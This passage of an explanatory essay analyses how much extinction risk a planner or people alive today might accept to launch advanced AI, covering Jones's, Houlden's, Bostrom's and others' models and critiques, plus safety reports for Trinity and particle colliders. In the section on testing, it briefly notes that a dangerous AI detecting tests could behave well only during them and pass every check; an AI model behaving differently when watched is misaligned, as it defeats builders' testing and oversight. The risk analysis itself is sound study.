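The planner accepts more total risk from a safer AI, because it is worth running for longer. The 33% is therefore not a limit on how dangerous an AI may be. If the yearly risk were 0.5%, the same stopping rule would allow 140 years of use and a 50% chance of extinction.

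Jones's second model is closer to a launch decision. The planner either adopts the AI permanently, at a single immediate risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If W is the expected welfare without the AI and G is the welfare from a successful launch, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W/G. This is equivalent to requiring a probability of success of at least p\*, with the value of extinction set at zero.

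| Curvature (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the mortality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For an AI that only speeds up growth, the required probability of safety is therefore 65% with nearly logarithmic utility, 95% with γ = 2 and 98% with γ = 3. The γ = 2 figure in the infinite-consumption column is below 14% because ordinary growth will eventually make people rich anyway, which halves what the AI can add.

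People with the same γ who agree on every fact about the AI can still disagree about whether to run it, because their consumption differs. With γ = 2, a person on half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and in the simple model would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4%. A person on twice the average would refuse any yearly risk above 0.8%.

### Longer lives

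With γ = 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra televisions do. An AI that speeds up science might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves mortality, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29%.

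Almost all of this comes from the longer lives. With mortality halved but growth at an ordinary 2%, the same formula still gives an acceptable risk of about 26%. The model discounts future welfare by 1% a year on top of mortality, so halving mortality increases the discounted years of life from 50 to about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about as much as a certain 50, so a risk of about 25% is worth taking in the model.

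But the planner adds up welfare across the whole population, and the birth rate stays the same when deaths fall. Longer lives count only because they make the population larger. If people had fewer children and the population stayed the same size, the acceptable risk would fall back to 4.9%.

The same formula can describe one living person who discounts the future by 1% a year and doesn't care about later generations. That person does gain from living longer, and should accept a 29% risk of extinction. (Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation is also done from the standpoint of people already alive.) So the case for a large gamble is strong for people who want to live longer themselves, but much weaker for a planner who sees one long life as no better than two shorter ones.

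### Future generations

Discounting gives people in the distant future very little weight. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the extinction risk that is acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. The acceptable risk approaches zero as discounting disappears, because extinction then destroys an endless future, while wealth adds only a limited amount of welfare to each year of it.

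Halving mortality reverses this result too. With the lower discount rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% because the population now grows faster forever. That seems a poor reason to risk humanity's survival, since space and resources might limit the population, and people can have more children without a dangerous AI. Jones also gives a more modest example, in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. The population doubles once, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%.

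Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to continue or rebuild. Giving extinction extra weight lowers every figure in the table, and so does allowing for failures worse than extinction. If an unfriendly AI could create a future as bad as the successful one is good, the 4.9% falls to 2.4%.

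The models also leave out the possibility that a friendly AI might reduce later extinction risk, as it does in Binder's model. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that later extinction risk doesn't change the answer in the simple model as long as the planner's choice doesn't affect that risk. A friendly AI that reduced it would be worth a larger gamble.

### Growth without AI, and a pause for safety work

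In the simple model, the economy stops growing as soon as the planner switches the AI off. Houlden instead assumes that it would grow at 2% a year without AI. This weakens the case for running the AI in two ways, because the AI adds less growth and extinction destroys a richer future. With nearly logarithmic utility, AI growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. With γ = 2 or 3, the planner no longer runs the AI. The change matters less if AI growth is very fast.

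Houlden also considers a six-month pause before launching an AI that gives 30% growth. He assumes that safety work during the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause increases the value of the future, by as much as 3.27%, only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In his other cases, it lowers welfare by around 0.4%.

The most risk-averse planners gain least from a pause because they would run this AI for only a few years anyway. With γ = 2 the total risk is about 5%, so reducing the yearly risk by a tenth lowers the total by only half a percentage point, which doesn't make up for the delay. A planner with nearly logarithmic utility would run the AI for decades and so has much more risk to remove.

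Houlden then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The best pauses he originally reported include one of five years, which lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and one of 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27%. In August 2025 he announced that, because of an error, his code had missed better solutions, including some in which the planner should pause.

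These results depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk. At 10% a year, halving the risk takes about seven years. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a scenario in which an AI company that devotes all its computing power to safety can halve the risk in 2.9 months. At that speed, a six-month pause would remove about three-quarters of the risk. Gan fits the 2.9-month figure to the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the true rate. If Gan's figure is even roughly right, Houlden's model greatly understates the value of a pause.

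Spending can also reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes a one-off extinction risk of 1% that spending could halve. He finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of its national income on reducing this risk every year for a decade, even if future generations are given no weight. A planner who can reduce the risk that much has a better alternative to launching now, so the acceptable risk today is lower than in Jones's original model.

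### When the planner would rather not build the AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter conclusion. They compare 1.75% growth under human control with a takeover by an AI that brings faster growth if its aims are good and immediate extinction if they aren't. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts a 45% risk under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% when γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% when γ is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table gives it as a proportion, 0.0028.)

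Curvature explains only part of this. Their figures fit a consumption level today about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing. With γ = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones estimates 6. Rescaling their utility function to match his estimate gives an acceptable risk of about 16% with γ = 1.5 and 8% with γ = 2. What people pay for their own safety doesn't support the stricter figures, though anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than the individual deaths it involves may still prefer them.

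Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that comes some time after the AI takeover. If that extinction were certain, their planner would accept the AI only if people had at least 196 years first, with γ = 1.5. Under logarithmic utility, 42 years of rapid growth would be enough. That is hard to accept as a judgement about humanity's future, and it shows how much a 3% discount rate affects the result.

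The planner may also reject the AI when two small risks combine. Suppose there is an immediate extinction risk of 3 in 100,000, and an AI with good aims might still go wrong after 50 years because nobody can correct it. With γ = 2, the planner rejects the AI at every growth rate and discount rate tested. With γ at 1.5 or 2, the planner also rejects it if the danger rises as the economy grows, unless the link is extremely weak. Extra consumption soon adds little to welfare, while the danger continues to increase.

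### Doubt about the risk figure

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up." For a one-off launch, a planner who is unsure of the risk should use its average. If the planner sees a 90% chance that the risk is 2% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the average is 6.8%. With γ = 2, the planner would launch at a risk of 2% but not at 6.8%. Uncertainty that is skewed towards high risks therefore favours caution, as does any chance to learn more before launching.

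In the simple model, though, the planner may run the AI for longer when unsure how dangerous it is. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 2% risk of extinction each year. Each year that humanity survives makes it more likely that the AI is harmless, so each extra year adds less risk. With logarithmic utility, the planner never switches the AI off and accepts a total risk approaching 50%. With γ = 2, the same uncertainty lengthens the run only from about four and a half years to five.

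Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With γ = 2, both are too high for an AI that only speeds up growth, though 5% barely exceeds the limit. Both are far below the 29% that the planner accepts if the AI also halves mortality and the population grows as a result.

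## Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

Jones's planner accepts a much larger risk once AI can lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, treats longer life as the main benefit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and asks what risk of extinction people alive today should accept to get it. He now argues that launching a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person, could raise their life expectancy even if it would probably kill them.

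Bostrom compares building such an AI to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table (a transition risk), but without the operation the patient has only months to live, with a small daily risk of death that keeps adding up (a state risk). Everyone else is in the same position over a longer period. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and a superintelligence with good aims might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing.

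The calculation counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. An *impersonal* view also counts people whose birth depends on what we do now. The critic habryka, commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives an example where the two views differ. Suppose everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. Humanity would end, but very little would have gone wrong on a person-affecting view based only on welfare. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later work, which he says might never get done.

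### Launch now or never

Suppose people must either launch a superintelligence today or never have one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that with it, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, about 0.07% a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

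If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about **97%**. The required probability of success is only 3%. This is the formula for p\* again, with extinction at 0, G at 1,400 and W at 40.

If the AI would add only 20 years, G is 60 and the limit falls to 33%. The general formula also allows for better lives. A constant yearly death rate of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m. Let m₀ and m₁ be the death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life. Launching is then worthwhile when

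**x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀).**

| Quality of life after launch | Limit if people then live 1,400 years | Limit if people then live 60 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

One commenter asked whether everyone would get the longer life or only billionaires. If one person in a hundred lived for 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be about 54 years and the limit on acceptable risk would be 25%.

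Another pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if it left most people in permanent servitude. If every failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the limit would drop from 97% to 49%. Bostrom mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, which would have the opposite effect. The tolerable chance of misalignment would then be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

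### Choosing when to launch

The 97% limit comes from comparing launching with never launching. But a heart patient may be able to wait for a better surgeon. If people can launch later, after more safety work, they stand to lose much more than 40 years of life by launching today, so the acceptable risk is lower.

In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is p = p₀e^(−rt). The expected remaining life of someone alive today is

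E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

Waiting a little longer raises the chance of success at the rate rp. Meanwhile people die at the rate m₀, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. Those who survive also enjoy the extra time before the launch, which is worth m₁ per year when measured as a fraction of a 1,400-year life. The best moment to launch is when the gains equal the loss:

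rp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p),

or

**p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).**

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk has fallen to 19%. The table shows this threshold for other rates of progress, with the best delay from three starting points.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
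| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of the 31, a slip that a commenter found by rerunning the model.)

The longest delays come when safety work makes fairly slow progress, because both no progress and very fast progress favour an early launch. If safety work achieves nothing, people who wait die of other causes before the launch, so they should launch at once unless the risk of extinction is above 97%, and would do so at a risk of 95%. If it cuts the risk by 99% a year, a year of waiting removes nearly all the danger, and people launch at a risk of half a percent because there is little reason to wait longer.

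Bostrom's threshold has almost the same form as Binder's, d/(a + d). The main difference is that Binder counts only disasters that would end humanity as the danger of waiting, while Bostrom counts every ordinary death. These deaths occur at a rate of 2.5% a year in his model, so his threshold is 19%, while Binder's could be as low as 1%.

That 2.5% overstates deaths during the first years of waiting by a factor of about three. It gives the right average of 40 years, but it assumes that the risk of death is the same every year, when most people die near the end of a long life. The actual 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8% of the world's population each year. Putting that figure into the formula lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so 0.8% understates deaths during a long wait.

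### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3% a year and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. He also assumes that extra years lose value as people get more of them, like extra consumption in Jones's model. He takes the curvature, γ = 0.26, from studies in health economics.

The table adds these one at a time, with safety work cutting the risk by 10% a year in the last three columns.

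| Model | Limit if the choice is now or never | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Plus 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Plus life twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Plus declining value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

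Discounting more than halves the now-or-never limit because it shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, while the 40 years that people already expect shrink only to 18. Several commenters complained that 1,400 is an arbitrary number, and Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary. But with a 3% discount rate, even a billion years are worth only 33.3 years today, compared with 32.6 for 1,400, so a much larger number would barely change the results.

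If life after the launch is no better than life now, a higher discount rate always favours waiting longer. But if it is twice as good, a higher rate can favour launching earlier, because impatient people want the better life sooner. In that case, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

No outcome is good enough to justify launching immediately regardless of the risk. With a 3% discount rate and progress of 10% a year, people should wait if the risk is above 34%, even if life after the launch would be infinitely good. Above that level, waiting raises their chance of getting that life by more than the chance of dying first lowers it.

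In the full model, the risk remaining at launch depends far more on the speed of safety work than on the starting risk. With progress of 10% a year, starting risks of 50%, 80% and 99% all fall to 21% or 22% by launch. With progress of 50% a year, the risk at launch is about 4%, and with 90% a year it is 1.3%. With progress of only 1% a year, a starting risk of 50% falls to 48% by launch.

### A pause at the last moment

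Safety work will probably progress at an uneven rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the AI itself, they can examine it, test it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects progress to surge at that point, then slow as researchers run out of easy problems. In his illustrative schedule, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that.

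If AGI were available today and safety progress in the third stage were 5% a year, the best pause would be about four months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each pause ends when progress slows down in the assumed schedule, so these figures are only as reliable as the guess about when that happens. The first 1.3 years cut the risk by almost half, so people who start at 50% would launch with a 26% chance of killing everyone.

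In Bostrom's model, it is often better to reach AGI sooner, so that the burst of safety work can begin. Suppose AGI is due in five years and launching it today would carry a 20% risk. If people could speed up its development without limit, they should build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Pausing before launch is good advice only if the pause happens. Bostrom says the leading AI company is no more than a few months ahead, so a company that pauses for over a year will probably lose its lead. If rivals force it to launch at once, everyone faces the full 20% risk. Five years of ordinary safety work, removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, would have reduced that to 12%.

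Bostrom also worries that a pause could go wrong. One that comes too early could use up people's willingness to pause later, when it would do more good. A ban in one country could move the work to a less careful country, or from companies to the military. Computers and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, and AI would then advance more abruptly when it ended. A worldwide ban might never end. He thinks the safest pause is one where the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

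### Launching on the results of tests

In the testing model, unlike the earlier models, the builders don't know how risky their AI is. When AGI first becomes available, the risk of launching it is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Safety work then reduces the risk, whatever it is, on the schedule of fast and slow progress described above.

The builders run a test each time the work has cut the risk by another fifth. The AI fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk, so an AI with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time. A single test is little help in distinguishing those two, but an AI with a 95% risk will usually fail.

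The builders use Bayes' rule to update their estimate after every result. The first test comes after about two months. By then, the seven possible risks have fallen to between 0.8% and 79%, with an average of 40%. If the AI passes, the low values become more likely and the average drops to 24%. If it fails, the average rises to 64%.

The builders then decide whether to launch or keep working. Bostrom finds the best policy by starting from a distant final date and working backwards in steps of 0.05 years, comparing the value of launching at each step with the value of waiting for more safety work and results. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly the work is going, so an estimated risk of 24% might justify waiting while progress is fast but launching once it has slowed down.

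If AGI is available now and the third stage of safety work brings safety progress of 5% a year, builders without tests to tell a safe AI from a dangerous one should always pause for 3.9 years. With tests, they launch after an average of 1.4 years if the AI's true initial risk was 1%, and after 8.9 years if it was 99%. Overall, testing lengthens the average delay to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

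In other cases, testing helps by making the launch earlier. If the third stage brings 10% a year, the average delay falls from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off because they get the benefits about two years sooner.

Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing raises expected utility only slightly, by 0.06% to 3.6%. He attributes the small gains mostly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, and notes that real tests could also show researchers what to fix.

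These tests are better than real ones in one important way, though, because the AI fails them exactly as often as a launch would lead to catastrophe. Each test is like a trial launch that can't hurt anyone. Kaur's warning about models that can detect a test applies here, since a dangerous AI that behaved well only during tests would pass every time, and builders following Bostrom's policy would launch it early. Bostrom points out that the policy also requires people who are willing to wait when a test goes badly.

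### Future generations

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores everyone who has not yet been born. In 2003, Bostrom took future people into account and argued that even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Häggström thinks that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusions readers draw, because he said he was considering only existing people, but that Bostrom is responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first.

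Habryka makes a similar criticism and adds that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on tiny chances of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, or as one faction in a "moral parliament" where different ethical theories have votes. He thinks working out what each part implies is useful. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

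That seems true of governments, but habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all. One commenter calculated how much the difference matters, using the simplest timing model with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. For people who care only about themselves, the best launch date is eight months away, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of all future generations, they can wait 11 years, which reduces the risk at launch from 19% to about 6% and still gives them a life expectancy of about 1,000 years.

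If we accept the same small sacrifice, no launch in Bostrom's first timing table is immediate. Every delay is at least four years longer, and many are 10 to 20 years longer, though the extra wait achieves nothing where safety work makes no progress. The case for launching soon therefore depends on something close to complete indifference to future people. Habryka also complained that the paper often omits its conditions, which is partly fair. Its conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only for people now alive.

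### Would people accept the gamble?

Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects in the comments that a count of good years leaves out things people want, such as happy children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand.

Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes. He says the desire to see one's children live well favours a later launch, but people also love their parents, who have less time to wait, and the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks a preference against the end of the world belongs in the impersonal analysis he put aside. This is awkward, because the people who have this preference are alive now.

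Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion also looks too small. With γ = 0.26, a person would stake their whole remaining life on a 60% chance of doubling it. Bostrom says that few people would do so at 50%, and it seems unlikely that many more would at 60%.

Bostrom notes that his probability of extinction could also be read as the expected share of people who die. Another commenter argued that, on this reading, the simplest model would justify killing 97% of people today to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, yet it would be better for future generations than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children.

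Bostrom answered that he had not offered 97% as an acceptable risk, and that it would be highly misleading to say so. Under its assumptions, the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It leaves out how the years are distributed and the declining value of extra years, and he built the later models partly to deal with such omissions. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from letting a risky technology go ahead.

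Bostrom's explanation of what the model shows is right, though his paper labels the figures in that table "acceptable AI-risk". It doesn't fully answer the commenter, who pointed out that the same argument applies to the later models at lower percentages. In the full model, with progress of 10% a year, the launch still happens at a risk of about 21%, and few people would agree to kill a fifth of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

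The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides alone and risks only their own life, whereas launching an AI risks everyone's. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree to a launch. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the trade-offs, and that someone can analyse an AI launch without settling who should decide on it. That is a reason to write the paper, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on it.

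Consent would be hard to get because people's interests differ so much. In the simplest timing model, with progress of 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch when the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom says that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He concludes that a *prioritarian* policy, which gives extra weight to the worst off, would bring the launch forward.

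Bostrom rejects the view that people have had enough of life at around 70 and that the real misfortune is dying young. If that view were right, that conclusion could change, because the young would have the stronger claim and they have time to wait. He thinks old age seems a good time to stop mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

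### Better medicine without superintelligence

Bostrom's figures assume that people will keep dying at today's rate unless someone launches a superintelligence. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate by 90%, the average person would have 400 years left. The now-or-never limit would fall only from 97% to 71%. But with progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to 1.7% instead of 19%, because people who expect to live for centuries have time to wait for a much safer AI.

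People could start waiting for a safe AI before anti-aging treatments arrived. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death for them as waiting less than ten years does now.

He also tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to one in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists, even before anyone launches it. For a starting risk of 50%, with AGI available now and slow progress in the third stage, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. If the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%, it grows to 14.9 years.

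One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although he says it could postpone the best launch date considerably. Most of his tables in effect set its probability at zero. This is a serious gap, since many people now in their twenties and thirties have 50 years left in which a breakthrough could help them. Others asked why he had ignored *cryonics*, the preservation of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them.

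Bostrom replied that work on either preservation or ageing would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. He thinks there is a decent chance that current preservation methods already work, but hardly anyone uses them. Progress against ageing has been slow, and even good treatments might be too expensive for most people. AI that falls short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come late. War, engineered plagues and social collapse would remain dangerous even if people stopped ageing. But if people could somehow be made safe from both ageing and these other dangers, he wrote, the person-affecting view would itself favour developing AI much more slowly.

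## Safety reports for the first atomic bomb and the Large Hadron Collider

Jones and Bostrom start from a figure for the risk of disaster, which they don't have to defend, and work out what people should do about it. Physicists had to defend theirs before they tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and before they switched on large particle colliders, because people had thought of ways each might destroy the world. The physicists wrote down their reasons for expecting the world to survive, and critics have been looking for mistakes in those reasons ever since.

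### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that its nitrogen nuclei fused. The energy released by fusion might then heat more air and spread the reaction around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he later told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

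A fire like this can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up their comparison of the two rates in a classified report in 1946, the year after the test (code-named Trinity). Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*), so the three physicists considered a worst case in which any two nuclei that touched would fuse and every fusion would release as much energy as possible. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it, though the margin narrowed as the temperature rose.

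They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but left open a remote chance that the air could burn in a more complicated way than they had analysed. They also wrote that further work was highly desirable, because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured these reactions with an accelerator built for the purpose. Fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the measurements, along with later calculations, improved the assurance from "one in a million" to one in many trillions. The Trinity physicists had been right, but they went ahead with the test years before anyone could check one of the main quantities in their argument.

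### Compton's three in a million

The 1946 report gives no probability of disaster. The usual figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

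There was probably no such calculation. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) found no basis in the 1946 report for deriving a probability. Kent asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

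Many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place. But Kent knows of no attempt by Compton to correct the article, although it portrayed him as willing to risk everyone's lives. Kent infers that Compton probably did make the remark attributed to him.

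In his memoir, Compton wrote that the bombs must never be made without "a firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea, but he gave no number for how sure that conclusion had to be. LaForge quotes the passage in *Trinity Bomb Test*, taking it from a book by Toby Ord. There is good evidence that Compton demanded near-certainty, though the evidence that he ever put a figure on it is weak.

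If the figure was real, it required a 99.9997% probability of safety. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant an expected 7,000 deaths. Many people would have accepted that to keep Hitler from getting the bomb first, but Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* points out that Germany had surrendered before the Trinity test. A limit that made sense in 1942 should have become stricter by July 1945, because not testing the bomb would no longer have been so bad.

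### Colliders and cosmic rays

A particle collider accelerates beams of particles to almost the speed of light and smashes them together. Critics have worried about three disasters. A collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, creating a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. It might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might create a tiny black hole that swallows the Earth.

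The main reply is the *cosmic-ray argument*. The Moon and the stars have survived billions of years of being hit by high-energy particles from space, many of them with more energy than any collider can produce.

When a cosmic ray strikes something at rest, whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may fly off harmlessly. A collider smashes two beams together head-on, so its products could move slowly enough to do damage. Physicists have had to amend the cosmic-ray argument to account for this difference.

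In 1999, two groups estimated upper limits on the risk of a catastrophe from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in the United States. Dar and colleagues argued that slow strangelets from collisions in space would end up inside stars and destroy them. From the observed rate of exploding stars, they put the risk of a sudden catastrophe during RHIC's ten years of operation at less than 2 in 100 million. Busza and colleagues based their limits on the survival of the Moon. After revision, these ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were.

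Both groups at first presented these limits as reassuring. Kent multiplied them by a world population of six billion, which gives up to 120 expected deaths under the limit from Dar and colleagues and up to 60,000 under the weakest limit from Busza and colleagues. Kent argues that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying the probability by the population is how expected deaths are calculated, though the head of a CERN safety panel called it "absurd".

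Some of the physicists' other remarks are hard to defend. In their first draft, Busza and colleagues described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but they dropped the remark after Kent objected. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, but their limit would allow about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that period.

An upper limit on the risk isn't an estimate of it. Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero, and Busza and colleagues thought theoretical arguments against strangelets were convincing by themselves. Kent objects to treating the limits alone as enough.

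Kent also tried to work out how low the risk of catastrophe should be. British rules for nuclear waste capped the risk of killing about five people at one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to the death of everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations lowers it to 1 in 10²².

Some people involved in collider policy preferred an "asteroid test", under which any risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that one danger doesn't justify adding another. The formula for the required probability, p\*, supports Kent. An asteroid threatens us whether or not the collider runs, so it reduces the value of both options in the same proportion and doesn't change p\*. The asteroid risk would matter only if running the collider could stop the asteroid, as a friendly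 AI might.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, is more powerful than RHIC, and most of the worry about it concerned black holes. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate. Its 2008 report relied instead on an argument about cosmic rays. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, criticises the 2008 report for obscuring this change. The 2008 report also said that tiny black holes presented "no conceivable danger", a stronger claim than the physics paper it relied on had made.

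### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues, using the collider reports as an example, that the probability of disaster given in a safety report is only the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Even if a report puts that probability at one in a billion, anyone deciding whether to go ahead also has to consider what happens if the argument is flawed.

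Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Then

**P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A).**

Suppose the report's figure, P(X|A), is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. We put the chance of disaster if it is flawed at one in a thousand too. The first term is about one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

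Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. If a refined calculation gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. To reduce the total further, people have to check the argument.

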